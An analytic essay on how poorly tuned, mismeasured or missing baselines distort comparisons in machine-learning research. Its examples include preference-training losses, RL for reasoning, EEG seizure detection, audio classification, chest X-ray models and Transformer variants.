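| Arena-Hard, Meng and colleagues | 16.6 | 7.5 | +9.1 |
| Arena-Hard, Gorbatovski and colleagues | 22.3 | 15.9 | +6.4 |

IPO's score on AlpacaEval 2 more than doubled, and SimPO went from leading to trailing slightly. The two studies' recipes differ in other ways too, so tuning may not explain the whole change. On Arena-Hard, SimPO kept about 70% of its lead and the confidence intervals don't overlap, so pairwise methods can sometimes be distinguished.

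The methods were tuned less equally than the grid suggests. On the 8B Llama model, Gorbatovski and colleagues tried only seven configurations for SimPO, because they fixed its learning rate and the ratio of γ to β. They tried 18 for DPO and 36 for NCA. The weak results of the pointwise methods are more convincing as a result, since NCA had about five times as many configurations as SimPO and still scored 4.4 points lower on AlpacaEval 2.

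They apparently chose the best settings using the benchmark scores themselves, which inflates every method's result a little. To check for lucky configurations, they averaged the scores of each method's three best configurations. On the 8B model, these averages ranged from 25.7% to 27.1% for the pairwise methods and from 20.3% to 22.8% for the pointwise ones.

### Comparing two answers or scoring each alone

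Comparing ORPO with ASFT is the cleanest test of what matters in a loss because, after the conversion, they use the same odds and differ only in whether they compare the answers. ORPO, which does compare them, scored 7.4 points higher than ASFT on AlpacaEval 2 with the 8B model. DPO also compares the answers but uses a different score from ORPO, and their results differed by 1.4 points.

The four pairwise methods led the other four by an average of 5.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.9 on Arena-Hard. Eight methods can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, so if the grouping were unrelated to performance, a perfect separation like this one, with every pairwise method ahead of all four others, would occur by chance once in 70 times (p = 0.014). With the 3B model, the average lead on AlpacaEval 2 was only half a point.

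Cal-DPO doesn't fit perfectly in the pointwise group, because its loss has one pairwise term as well as two pointwise terms. The pointwise terms pull the scores toward 1/(2β) and −1/(2β), which are about ±1,667 at Cal-DPO's best β on the 8B model, 0.0003. With targets this large, the pointwise terms probably dominate the loss, so the pointwise label is reasonable.

A further experiment weakens the claim that the choice of score is secondary. Gorbatovski and colleagues built pairwise and pointwise versions of two more scores. The pairwise version was better each time, but one of the scores, from a variant called forward-KL, did poorly either way. On the 14B Qwen model, its pairwise version averaged 28.4%, below all four of the original pointwise methods, which scored about 31%. It was 4.4 points below DPO, but only 0.9 points above forward-KL's pointwise version. Among the scores in common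 use, the choice between pairwise and pointwise thus matters more than the choice of score, but a bad score can make a larger difference than switching between pairwise and pointwise.

### Why the gap should appear at medium difficulty

Answers to some prompts get high scores from a model whether they are good or bad, and answers to other prompts get low ones. A pairwise loss ignores this general level, because adding the same number to both scores leaves their difference unchanged. A pointwise loss responds to it. Suppose ASFT gives the preferred answer a score of 3 and the rejected one a score of 2. The order is already right, but raising both scores by a small amount ε changes the loss by

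ε[σ(3) − 1 + σ(2)] = ε[0.95 − 1 + 0.88] = 0.83ε

The loss falls if both scores go down, so training spends effort on lowering them even though this does nothing for the ranking.

Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that this wasted effort matters only when the task is moderately hard for the model's capacity. If the task is very hard, neither kind of loss works well. If it is easy, the model can adjust the general level and still rank the answers correctly. In between, a pointwise loss uses up capacity that the model needs for the harder pairs.

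The language-model results fit this pattern. On an easy summarization task, seven of the eight methods won between 90% and 93% of comparisons with the reference summaries, and ASFT won 87%. The methods also scored similarly on AlpacaEval 2 when used to train the 3B model on the harder UltraFeedback data, but their scores differed clearly for the 8B Llama and Mistral models.

To test the mechanism, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained tiny networks on artificial pairs and added a constant to both scores for half of the prompts. Without the constant, all the losses ranked the pairs equally well. With it, the pairwise losses did clearly better in networks with three hidden units, but not in those with one or with more than four. This supports the explanation but doesn't predict which real tasks count as medium difficulty. They infer difficulty from the dataset and the model's size, without a separate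 measure, so the explanation is easier to fit to results than to test in advance.

### Turning ORPO and ASFT into two-stage methods

As published, ORPO and ASFT did not fit the common procedure because they have neither a separate SFT stage nor a β. Gorbatovski and colleagues moved the SFT loss into a separate stage and kept only the preference part for the second stage, reasoning that it already rewards making the preferred answer likely. In ASFT, for example, the preference part simplifies to −log p_w − log(1 − p_l), and the first term is itself a form of SFT loss.

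They tested this change on the 8B Llama model, using UltraFeedback for both stages:

| Procedure | ORPO, AlpacaEval 2 | ORPO, Arena-Hard | ASFT, AlpacaEval 2 | ASFT, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original single stage | 14.8 | 8.4 | 14.5 | 7.5 |
| SFT stage, then the full original loss | 13.4 | 7.7 | 11.4 | 7.5 |
| SFT stage, then the preference part only | 24.1 | 15.3 | 16.4 | 10.6 |

Adding an SFT stage did not help on its own. Scores improved only when the researchers also removed the SFT loss from the second stage. Together, these changes raised ORPO's score on AlpacaEval 2 by 9.3 points and ASFT's by 1.9. With the same SFT stage, DPO scored 23.4% and 17.5%.

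They then multiplied the log odds by β, so that β = 1 gives the unscaled loss. In the main experiment on the 8B model, tuning β added 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT on AlpacaEval 2. Subtracting these gains from the final scores leaves about 24.8% for ORPO and 12.6% for ASFT, which would put ORPO two points behind DPO instead of 1.4 ahead. On the summarization task, β added 7.0 points for ORPO and 43.4 for ASFT.

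These changes improve ORPO and ASFT, so they do not handicap the two methods. But they remove the single-stage training that ORPO and ASFT were meant to offer. The table of results for the eight losses shows that ORPO's way of comparing answers works about as well as DPO's, but not that ORPO as published does. In the first row of the conversion table, single-stage ORPO trails DPO by 8.6 points on AlpacaEval 2. Someone who wants to avoid a second stage would need to weigh that gap against the resources the stage requires. Gorbatovski and colleagues describe the converted losses as a means of consistent evaluation, not as new methods.

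Training in a single stage may save little. In experiments that varied the amount of SFT data, every method reached at least 95% of its full result with about 10% of UltraChat, or 21,000 conversations. Converted ORPO also keeps its other practical advantage of not needing a reference model in memory.

### Agreement and disagreement in other studies

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, reached a similar conclusion about DPO with a different design. Li trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on school math problems, using DPO and 19 other losses with five seeds each. After a Bonferroni correction, none of the 19 was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. DPO averaged 49.8%, while ORPO had the highest score, 53.9%, and SimPO the lowest, 38.2%.

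This experiment could not have detected a moderate gain. DPO's scores varied by 2.3 points between seeds, so a loss function with a similar spread would have needed a lead of roughly six points to pass the significance test. Li also reports that a bug in the data shuffling gave 12 of the 20 loss functions the same final training loss on all five seeds. That is hard to reconcile with the spread in accuracy listed for every loss function, so the significance tests warrant some caution.

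SimPO's poor result probably comes from its settings. Li did not tune the methods separately and lists β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 for SimPO, whereas Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5. The preferred answer meets SimPO's margin when its average log-probability per token exceeds the rejected answer's by γ/β. With β = 2 and γ = 1, its typical token probability must be 1.65 times as high as the rejected answer's. With Li's settings, it must be e^5, or about 148, times as high, which almost no pair of answers can reach.

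ORPO's first place may also have little to do with preferences. Its loss includes SFT on the preferred answers, and plain SFT scored 54.4% in Li's main comparison at the same model size. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) classifies SimPO and ORPO as algebraically equivalent, yet they finished 15.7 points apart here, so losses of similar form can behave very differently when one has unsuitable settings or an extra term.

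At 7 billion parameters, the order in Li's study reversed: SimPO scored 85.8%, DPO 83.9%, and SFT 76.4%. Much of this reflects how the models formatted their answers, because the main score counts an answer only if it has the expected form. Under a more lenient rule, SimPO falls to about 80.9% and SFT rises to about 80.3%, which shrinks SimPO's lead from 9.4 points to less than one.

Li's results are also relevant to the older dispute about PPO. With the 1.5-billion-weight model, a reinforcement-learning method related to PPO scored 58.0% and DPO scored 49.1%. On a harder set of math problems, which the models had not trained on, the two methods scored nearly the same, at 26.6% and 26.5%.

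SimPER would be a useful test of the pairwise explanation. Its loss has two separate terms, one that raises the typical token probability of the preferred answer and one that lowers that of the rejected answer, so it is pointwise by Gorbatovski's definition. Yet Xiao and colleagues report that it beats SimPO, a pairwise method, on several models. Gorbatovski and colleagues did not include SimPER among their eight losses.

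## Baselines measured incorrectly or left out

The baselines so far mostly looked weak because they were poorly tuned. A baseline can also get the wrong score because of a bug or unsuitable test settings, and sometimes the strongest baseline is missing from the table. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) first measured a gain of 40.00 points from reinforcement learning on AIME 2025, a mathematics test, but it had compared the trained model with a copy of the weights saved one epoch too early. Compared with the weights from which training had actually started, the gain was 1.46 points. The same correction turned a loss of 10.9 points on a summarization test into a gain of 5.8. The researchers found the mistake in the recorded file path. Checking the baseline's scores had not exposed it, because nearly all of them matched.

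### Reasoning tests with 30 questions

Developers often train a model to reason by having it write several solutions to a mathematics problem and using a program to check the final answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) then makes the correct solutions more likely. Unlike preference training, this doesn't require judgments about which answer people prefer. Many groups published variants of the technique after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. That April, *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested how reliable the reported gains were.

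A language model picks each token at random from the probabilities it computes, so it can solve a problem in one run and fail it in the next. When the same trained model was tested with 20 different random seeds, its score varied by up to 15 points on AIME'24 and 13 on AMC'23. AIME'24 has only 30 problems and AMC'23 only 40, so one more correct answer on AIME'24 adds 3.3 points.

Other test settings had effects of similar size:

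- Changing the temperature, which controls how random the choices are, moved scores by up to 15 points. Changing top-p, which excludes unlikely tokens, moved them by up to 8.
- The same model scored up to 8 points differently on AIME'24 when Hochlehnert and colleagues ran it on different computing clusters.
- One model scored 22.2% with one evaluation program and 17.7% with another, while a second model scored 26.6% with both.
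- A low limit on answer length cut off solutions before they were complete. Leaving out the chat format that a model had learned also lowered its score.

A paper that copies its baseline from elsewhere can report a gain of several points that comes only from differences in testing. Averaging over several runs reduces the random part of those differences. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, the average of ten runs has one of 5/√10, or about 1.6. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small tests, but averaging does not correct for a badly chosen temperature.

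### RL and fine-tuning scored alike

They then scored published models with one evaluation program, choosing the best sampling settings for each. The table groups some of the results by the network each model was trained from. R1-Distill is DeepSeek's own model, made by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on solutions generated by the much larger R1.

| Starting network | Further training | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | MATH500 |
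|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B | None | 11.3 | 5.7 | 51.7 |
| | RL (Oat-Zero) | 16.0 | 6.7 | 73.5 |
| | SFT (R1-Distill) | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| | R1-Distill, then RL (Open-RS1) | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| | R1-Distill, then RL (DeepScaleR) | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | None | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| | RL (SimpleRL-Zoo) | 22.7 | 10.7 | 76.9 |
| | RL (LIMR) | 30.7 | 7.8 | 76.5 |
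| | RL (Oat-Zero) | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| | SFT (R1-Distill) | 52.3 | 39.0 | 94.1 |

RL clearly helped the untrained networks on MATH500, where the three 7B versions gained 12 to 15 points. On the newer AIME'25 they gained at most 2 points, which is within the noise. Hochlehnert and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting to older tests.

RL added much less to R1-Distill. The Open-RS models were reported to gain 10 to 15 points on several tests, but in the retest they showed no significant improvement over their starting point. But DeepScaleR kept gains of about 8 points on both AIME tests, so the paper's summary overstates its results when it says that RL methods bring no meaningful gains.

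SFT produced the best models in this comparison and also held up better on AIME'25. But R1-Distill learned from a stronger model's written solutions, while the RL models had to find their own. R1-Distill could also write up to 32,768 tokens per answer, compared with only 4,096 for the Qwen2.5-Math versions. The table shows that copying a strong teacher worked well for small models, but it doesn't show that SFT is the better learning method in general.

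### Published and corrected starting scores

*Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, May 2025) examined seven widely shared RL papers. It compared the scores each paper reported for its model before RL with figures from the model's developer or from Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most of the papers reported much lower starting scores than those sources did. In several cases, the model's score after RL was lower than its properly measured score before RL.

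One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, had attracted attention by reporting that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved even when the rewards were random or wrong. It put the starting score on MATH500 at about 49%, whereas the standardized figure is 64.3%. Subtracting this difference from the reported gains gives the last column:

| Reward during training | Reported gain | Gain from a start of 64.3% |
|---|---|---|
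| Correct answers | 28.8 | about 13.5 |
| Agreement with the model's most common answer | 26.5 | about 11 |
| Deliberately wrong answers | 24.6 | about 9 |
| Random | 21.4 | about 6 |
| Correct format only | 16.4 | about 1 |

The last column mixes two evaluations, because the score after RL still comes from the original paper. A reader raised this objection when the essay was discussed on LessWrong, an online forum. A better test setup might add 15 points to every model, before and after RL, and leave the gain unchanged. Chandak and colleagues agreed that someone should ideally re-evaluate all the models in one setup, but said that, to their knowledge, the papers had not released the trained models. They added that two other RL papers had measured starting scores of 63.6% and 64.8% for the same network. It seems right to conclude, as the reader did, that the seven papers provided too little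 evidence for their claims, which is weaker than saying that the claims are false.

Hochlehnert and colleagues partly fill the gap, since they scored models the same way before and after RL. Their gains of 12 to 15 points on MATH500 come from other RL models but are close to the corrected 13.5 for training with correct answers, so roughly half of the gain reported for that training seems plausible. No such check exists for random rewards, and the remaining 6 points could easily come from the difference in test setups.

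Random rewards can still change a model. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested RL algorithms on a choice between two equally good options. A standard algorithm behaved as expected, but GRPO, a popular method for training reasoning models, drifted toward the option the model already preferred. If a model's most likely answers are usually correct, this drift could raise its score without teaching it anything.

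### Right answers in the wrong place

Chandak and colleagues suspected that the low starting scores came from unsuitable temperatures, too few example problems in the prompt, and programs that failed to find the model's answer. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, October 2026) measured the effect of the answer-reading program. On one multiple-choice question, the model wrote before RL that the correct answer was "B) 5 m/s", and after RL it put the letter B in a marked answer box. A program that reads only the box counts the first answer as wrong and the second as correct.

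Lyu gave general multiple-choice tests to four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each pair being one network before and after RL on mathematics. With scoring programs copied from public code, the average gain was 22.5 points. With a program that also accepted answers stated in the text, the gain on the same outputs was only 4.0 points. By this measure, 82% of the reported gain came from the format of the answers. When other language models read a sample of the answers instead, the figure was 77%.

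The effect depends on the models and the program. Format accounted for only about 2% of the gain for a pair of models with 32 billion weights, trained with a different recipe. It also accounted for almost none of the gain on ordinary mathematics problems, where both versions of a model nearly always used the box. Lyu chose the prompts and applied some of the programs to tests they were not intended for, so the 82% is not a correction to any published score. Anyone who has saved a model's answers can repeat the check without training anything.

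### Later results on RL for reasoning

Even a correctly measured gain from RL depends on the model's earlier training. In experiments with controlled pretraining data, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that RL added new abilities only when pretraining had not already covered the task heavily and the RL problems were neither too easy nor too hard for the model. *PRISM* (2026) reports that applying RL directly to two general models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, left their AIME scores near zero, but gains were large when an additional stage of training came before RL.

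Whether SFT ranks above RL also depends on what researchers measure. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), SFT lowered scores on general tests by 4 to 8 points on average, while RL left them almost unchanged. A comparison that used only mathematics tests would not have shown this drop.

### Seizure detection from random weights

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Researchers have pretrained large networks on unlabelled EEG recordings and then used them for medical tasks. In *Parameter-Efficient Self-Supervised Adaptation for EEG-FM under Fixed Computational Budgets*, Dani and Liebe (2026) proposed adding a step between these two stages that takes little computation. They continued the unlabelled training on recordings from the target dataset, but updated only the network's last layer.

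The benefit of the extra step was measured with a linear probe, a simple linear classifier trained on the frozen network's output. The baseline was the same probe on the network without that step. On CHB-MIT, a collection of recordings from children with epilepsy, the reported gains in ROC-AUC were 36.2 points for a network called BIOT and 29.5 for one called CBraMod. ROC-AUC is the percentage of cases in which a random seizure segment gets a higher rating than a random seizure-free segment, so guessing gives 50.

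The baselines scored only 46.9 and 54.1. Dani and Liebe concluded that the frozen networks had not captured the patterns of rare events such as seizures, and noted that all five seeds gave the same result. But changing the seed only shows random variation, so it would not reveal an error in the code that affected every run.

In *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*, Johny and Sankoorikal (2026) found that the adaptation step in the published code loaded the pretrained weights only if the user filled in a setting that none of the supplied files contained. By default, the code therefore compared an unadapted pretrained network with an adapted network that had started from random weights.

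The second problem affected the probe for CBraMod, a network trained to fill in hidden parts of a recording. Its final layer turns internal features back into a signal. The probe used that layer's output, although the network's developers had removed the layer for their own seizure tests. The code also put the frozen network into training mode at the start of every epoch, which turned on dropout, so the same recording gave different features each time.

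The table shows how the gains changed as Johny and Sankoorikal corrected these problems in their own version of the code.

| Setup | BIOT baseline | BIOT gain | CBraMod baseline | CBraMod gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 46.9 | +36.2 | 54.1 | +29.5 |
| Adaptation from random weights | 52.1 | +38.1 | 65.4 | +21.5 |
| Adaptation from pretrained weights | 52.1 | +0.5 | 65.4 | +8.7 |
| Pretrained weights and corrected probe | 55.0 | −0.6 | 92.0 | +0.01 |

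For BIOT, the correct starting weights were enough to remove the gain. For CBraMod, the probe mattered too, and its two faults made each other worse:

| Features for the probe | Dropout | CBraMod baseline | Gain from adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final signal layer | On | 65.4 | +8.7 |
| Final signal layer | Off | 83.3 | +2.1 |
| Internal features | On | 87.1 | +0.4 |
| Internal features | Off | 92.0 | +0.01 |

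Correcting both faults raised the baseline by 26.6 points. The frozen CBraMod then scored more than 8 points above the published result for the adapted version.

A probe on a BIOT network with random weights scored 90.1, compared with 55.0 for the pretrained network, but the test set contained only two patients. When Johny and Sankoorikal repeated the comparison with five different groups of test patients, the advantage of random weights shrank to 2 points, with a 95% interval from −13 to +17.

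They also tested adaptation on a second collection of seizure recordings, from 14 patients in Siena. With the probe's original training settings, adaptation improved BIOT by 9.2 points, but adaptation on random noise instead of brain recordings produced 7.6 of those points. When they tuned every probe over the same 30 settings, the baseline rose from 51.3 to 73.6 and the gain from adaptation fell to 1.7 points. Across 18 comparisons with tuned probes, the gains ranged from −1.1 to +5.7 points. Twelve were equivalent to zero within a margin of 3 points, and six were too uncertain to classify, so a modest benefit remains possible.

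The two problems do not fully explain the published numbers. No configuration reproduced the whole CHB-MIT table, and with its default settings the published code gave a CBraMod baseline of 84.2 instead of 54.1. Johny and Sankoorikal could not verify which settings Dani and Liebe had used, and lacked the data to check the gains on the paper's other two datasets, which the same code also handles.

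### A missing baseline for audio features

A correctly measured baseline is not enough if a stronger one is missing. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites McGreivy and Hakim's 2024 review of 76 papers that used machine learning to solve partial differential equations. All 76 claimed their methods were faster than numerical methods, but 60 understated how well the numerical methods perform.

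In *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (June 2026), Lafrance described correcting a baseline mistake in an earlier version of the work. The method uses TabICL, a network pretrained to classify the rows of a table by comparing them with labelled rows. Lafrance converted images, sounds, texts and molecules into lists of numbers and gave these to TabICL, usually after a step that moves the classes further apart.

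The earlier version compared the method with an untuned linear classifier on the same numbers. The method led by about 41 points on average on three audio datasets, and Lafrance classed these datasets as a separate group in which the method made up for poor features. The revised version added XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. Lafrance tuned XGBoost with 50 tries per dataset and also tuned the linear classifier.

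| Dataset and features | Gain over untuned linear classifier | Gain over strongest tuned baseline | Strongest tuned baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| UrbanSound8K, MFCC | about 46 | 7.3 | XGBoost |
| ESC-50, MFCC | about 41 | 18.7 | XGBoost |
| ESC-50, mel statistics | about 36 | 18.0 | Linear classifier |

MFCC features summarize a sound's spectrum in 40 numbers. A linear classifier can only take a weighted sum of these numbers, while decision trees can also use combinations, such as a high value of one with a low value of another. On ESC-50, a collection of everyday sounds, the untuned linear classifier reached about 23% accuracy, XGBoost about 45% and the new method about 64%. Using XGBoost as the baseline therefore removes more than half of the original gain on that dataset. For the mel statistics, another summary of the spectrum, just tuning the linear classifier halved the gain. The first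 figure for UrbanSound8K may be slightly too high, since the rounded accuracies Lafrance lists, 55% and 97%, differ by 42 points.

Lafrance writes that the rescue group "disappears entirely" with the better baselines. The group does disappear, but gains of 7 to 19 points remain on the three datasets. The method and the strongest tuned baseline were about equal on 30 of the 35 datasets in the main comparison, which covers several kinds of data.

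Some of the remaining gains may shrink. For features from large pretrained networks, the listed baseline is a tuned linear classifier, so the 9.2-point gain on one such audio dataset was apparently not measured against a tuned XGBoost. The method also has four variants. It matched or beat the baseline on 94.3% of the 35 datasets when Lafrance picked the best variant on the test data, but on only 77.1% when the variant was chosen on separate validation data.

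## Equal treatment against fidelity to the original design

Most of the mistakes described so far made a baseline look too weak, but a retest can also make a new method look too weak. To treat ten methods equally by running them on one network, researchers have to move most of them away from the conditions their inventors chose, and often have to rewrite them. If a gain then disappears, it may never have been real, or the researchers may have tested something worse than the published method.

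### Four designs for a comparison

| Design | What all methods share | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Inventors' released models | Test data and scoring | Which existing model should I use? |
| Inventors' code and recipe | Test data, usually training data | How well does each method work as published? |
| Shared recipe | Backbone, data and training settings | What does a method add to an existing setup without further tuning? |
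| Shared backbone, separate tuning | Backbone, data and tuning budget | How good can each method get for the same tuning effort? |

*Battle of the Backbones* (Goldblum, Souri and colleagues, 2023) compares downloaded pretrained image networks on tasks such as classification, object detection and image retrieval, using more than 1,500 training runs. Each network got an equally large hyperparameter search for the new task, but the networks had been pretrained by their developers on different data and with different amounts of tuning. Goldblum and colleagues call an exact like-for-like comparison infeasible, but argue that practitioners need to know how the existing models compare. Networks pretrained on labeled images, such as ConvNeXt-Base, did best overall. However, many of them had learned from larger datasets, and among networks pretrained on similar amounts of data, those trained without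 labels did better. The overall ranking is therefore useful for choosing a network to download, but would mislead someone choosing a pretraining method.

Running a method's original code preserves details that the paper may not mention, but it also preserves the inventors' mistakes. The released fine-tuning code for EVA-X, a network pretrained on chest X-rays, has no validation set and keeps whichever version of the model scores highest on the test set. Seelaboyina and Khan (2026) point this out in *Is a CNN–Transformer Ensemble Worth It When a Chest X-Ray Foundation Model...* and select the model on validation data instead. They got 0.828, slightly below the published 0.833, though they also used different augmentation.

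### A reversal on chest X-rays

Seelaboyina and Khan tested whether combining several general-purpose networks is still worthwhile when a network pretrained on X-rays is available. They compared EVA-X-S, a 22-million-weight version of EVA-X, to five networks pretrained on ImageNet and to an ensemble that averages their predictions. The task was to detect 14 findings, such as a collapsed lung, in 25,596 test images from 2,797 patients. The scores are ROC-AUC averaged over the findings, where random guessing would score 0.5.

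| System | Shared recipe | EVA-X recipe |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-X-S | 0.798 | 0.828 |
| DenseNet121, the best single ImageNet network | 0.808 | 0.805 |
| Ensemble of five ImageNet networks | 0.814 | 0.817 |

With the shared recipe, the ensemble beats EVA-X-S by 0.017 (95% interval 0.012 to 0.021). With the EVA-X recipe, EVA-X-S beats the ensemble by 0.011 (0.008 to 0.014), although the ensemble has ten times as many weights. Both comparisons look controlled. Switching to the EVA-X recipe raised EVA-X-S by 0.030 and hardly affected DenseNet121. With that recipe, three seeds gave 0.827 to 0.828 for EVA-X-S and 0.805 to 0.809 for DenseNet121, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

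The shared recipe trained all layers at the same learning rate, with batches of 32 images. The EVA-X recipe uses batches of 256 and a rate 2.5 times as high, so relative to batch size its rate is less than a third of the shared one. For EVA-X-S it also includes layer-wise decay, which trains each block at 0.55 times the rate of the block above it. Ten blocks down, the rate is about 0.25% of the top block's, so the early layers keep nearly everything they learned in pretraining, some of which the shared recipe may have erased. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because the recipes also differ in loss function and augmentation, and the study did not change these one at a time for EVA-X-S.

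One of the ImageNet networks, ViT-B/16, also became unstable during training under the shared recipe and scored only 0.705. It reached 0.787 in a rerun with a lower learning rate. With that rerun included, the ensemble scores 0.817 under the shared recipe too.

EVA-X-S still had some advantage in the second column. It was the only network with layer-wise decay, although ViT-B/16 could have used it too, and the five ImageNet networks did not get recipes of their own. Seelaboyina and Khan also added the second column's ImageNet runs after seeing their first results. They don't attribute the whole lead to pretraining on X-rays, because the networks also differ in architecture.

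### One recipe for all methods, or one for each

The Tencent retest of Transformer modifications used one recipe throughout. Zhao and colleagues argue that tuning each method separately would bring back the confound they wanted to remove, since one method may get more tuning than another. Giving each method the same number of runs doesn't guarantee equally thorough tuning. A method with four additional settings may need far more runs than a baseline whose good values are already well known, and someone has to choose which values to try. A fixed recipe prevents anyone from making these choices in favor of one method.

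A fixed recipe also makes any gains more convincing. QK-Norm and Softpick beat the baseline without tuning, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign that a useful modification can work under a common recipe. They accept that the recipe disadvantages some methods, especially those whose inventors recommend different settings, and limit their conclusions accordingly.

The optimizer and LoRA studies support the opposite view. Wen and colleagues found that Lion needs about six times as much weight decay as AdamW, and Lee and colleagues found that whether PiSSA or LoRA performs better depends on the shared learning rate. A shared setting is also rarely neutral, because someone tuned it for a particular model or method. The Tencent recipe closely follows the one Meta used for Llama 2, which the retest's baseline resembles. The baseline therefore benefits from Meta's earlier tuning, while the modifications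 get none.

The disagreement can be put as an equation. Call the score a method gives up by using the shared recipe instead of its own best one its recipe loss. Then

lead with own recipes = lead with shared recipe + recipe loss of new method − recipe loss of old method

For EVA-X-S and DenseNet121, if we take the better of the two recipes as each network's own, this gives −0.010 + 0.030 − 0 = +0.020. In the LoRA experiment at a learning rate of 0.0002, PiSSA led by 3.14 points, but LoRA lost 2.92 points from using the shared recipe and PiSSA lost none, so the remaining lead is 0.22. A shared recipe gives the right answer whenever both methods lose the same amount, even if the recipe is poor for both. But nobody knows the two losses without tuning.

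The optimizer and LoRA studies have the stronger case on what a method can achieve. The confound that worries Zhao and colleagues comes from unequal tuning, and researchers can largely avoid it by fixing the budget and the search ranges in advance. Lee and colleagues, for example, gave PiSSA and LoRA the same 12 learning rates. Some inequality will remain. In the preference-training retest, SimPO had seven configurations and NCA had 36, but publishing those numbers lets readers allow for the difference. The shared recipe is still the better test for an engineer who wants to add a module to a working system but can't tune it.

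Compute time is the main argument against separate tuning in pretraining. At about 16 hours per run, trying five learning rates for each of the Tencent retest's 20 configurations would take 67 days on one machine, compared with 13 days for a single run of each.

A compromise that takes less compute is to tune only where the result is ambiguous. HybridNorm, for example, did well at 1.2 billion weights but became unstable at 3 billion with every seed. A run with a lower learning rate, like the one that rescued ViT-B/16 in the X-ray study, might have shown whether the method or the training recipe caused the instability.

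### What a re-implementation can leave out

A shared codebase can also force changes to the method. The original Hyper-Connections mixes its parallel residual paths before and after each sublayer. The residual-path code in the Tencent codebase cannot access a sublayer's input, so Zhao and colleagues left out the mixing on the input side and the full remixing on the output side.

Their version combines the ordinary residual path with a slow running average of the sublayers' outputs, which at first moves about 10% of the way toward each new output. The average's contribution starts at zero, so the model begins as an ordinary Transformer. The test therefore shows that this simplified version does not help, but it is weak evidence about the published method.

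The retest simplified Selective Attention for a similar reason. Its version computes the mask separately in every layer because the shared code does not pass it from one layer to the next. The simplified method still scored above the baseline.

The most consequential change may be in Sigmoid Attention, the retest's largest failure. This method turns each score z into a weight separately, with the sigmoid function σ. The 2024 paper on the method by Ramapuram and colleagues recommends subtracting log n from each score, where n is the number of tokens. Zhao and colleagues instead started this bias at zero, let the model learn it, and divided every weight by n. For a text of 1,024 tokens, the two formulas give these weights:

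| Score z | Recommended: σ(z − log n) | Retest at the start: σ(z)/n |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0005 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.0010 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.0010 |

Both formulas give small weights to tokens with low scores, but only the recommended one lets a token with a high score receive nearly full weight. The re-implementation therefore introduced the cap of 1/1,024 on every weight, which no learned bias can raise and which probably caused the collapse on LAMBADA. The result is poor evidence against sigmoid attention as originally designed.

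The failure of AttnRes is harder to blame on the code. AttnRes replaces the residual path with a weighted average of earlier layers' outputs, and Zhao and colleagues checked their version line by line against the published formula. The vectors that determine the weights start with random entries of about 0.02. After the formula's normalization and scaling, the initial scores are also about 0.02, so each layer starts by averaging the earlier outputs almost equally. The starting values are therefore unlikely to have favored particular layers. The recipe could still be unsuitable, and the inventors reported their gains for much larger mixture-of-experts models.

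A re-implementation can also use different starting values from the original. LayerScale multiplies each sublayer's output by a learned factor, which the retest started at 0.0001. Zhao and colleagues describe this as the original value, but Touvron and colleagues, who introduced the method for image Transformers in 2021, used 0.00001 for 24-layer networks, the same depth as the retest's smaller model. Zhao and colleagues suggest that their small starting factor may have made the sublayers learn too slowly to catch up within 23 billion tokens, but they did not try other values.

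Even correctly copied settings can cause problems when the new setup is very different. *TextTeacher* (Nauen, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proposes training an image network to match its features to embeddings of image captions. It re-implements the competing methods in one framework, with shared general settings but with the loss weights and schedules from the original papers. One competitor, VL2Lite, transfers knowledge from CLIP to a small image network. Its inventors had tested it on small, specialized datasets, while *TextTeacher* used ImageNet. A small vision Transformer trained with VL2Lite scored 75.7% there, below the 77.6% that the same network reached without any added method.

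VL2Lite may not work well on ImageNet, or it may need a different loss weight there. Nauen and colleagues tried loss weights from 0 to 0.8 on ImageNet for their own method and chose 0.5. A similar search for VL2Lite would have made the comparison fairer, though it would have departed from the published settings.

*USB Gym* (Intharah, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is an extreme case of short training. It simulates an ultrasound probe that has to move until its image matches a target view. The team plugged 20 published methods into the part of the system that guides the probe, without tuning any of them. One was nnU-Net, a program for outlining organs in medical images. The team trained it for two epochs in the main comparison instead of the default 1,000. With its outlines, the probe ended 14.9 mm from the target on average, compared with 13.1 mm for the team's own U-Net. With only six test patients,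 this difference was within the uncertainty. The team measured the system's computing requirements on a single laptop, and limited computing power probably explains the short training.

The methods for steering the probe also differed in how their training began. The team's own controller first learned by imitation, while several published ones, including TD3, started from random weights. TD3 left the probe 20.2 mm from the target, farther than the 16.0 mm at which it had started. TD3 had learned to add the same push to every movement, whatever the image showed. Intharah and colleagues rightly say that such a result reflects the training they used, not the algorithm. Their overall conclusion also applies only to untuned methods.

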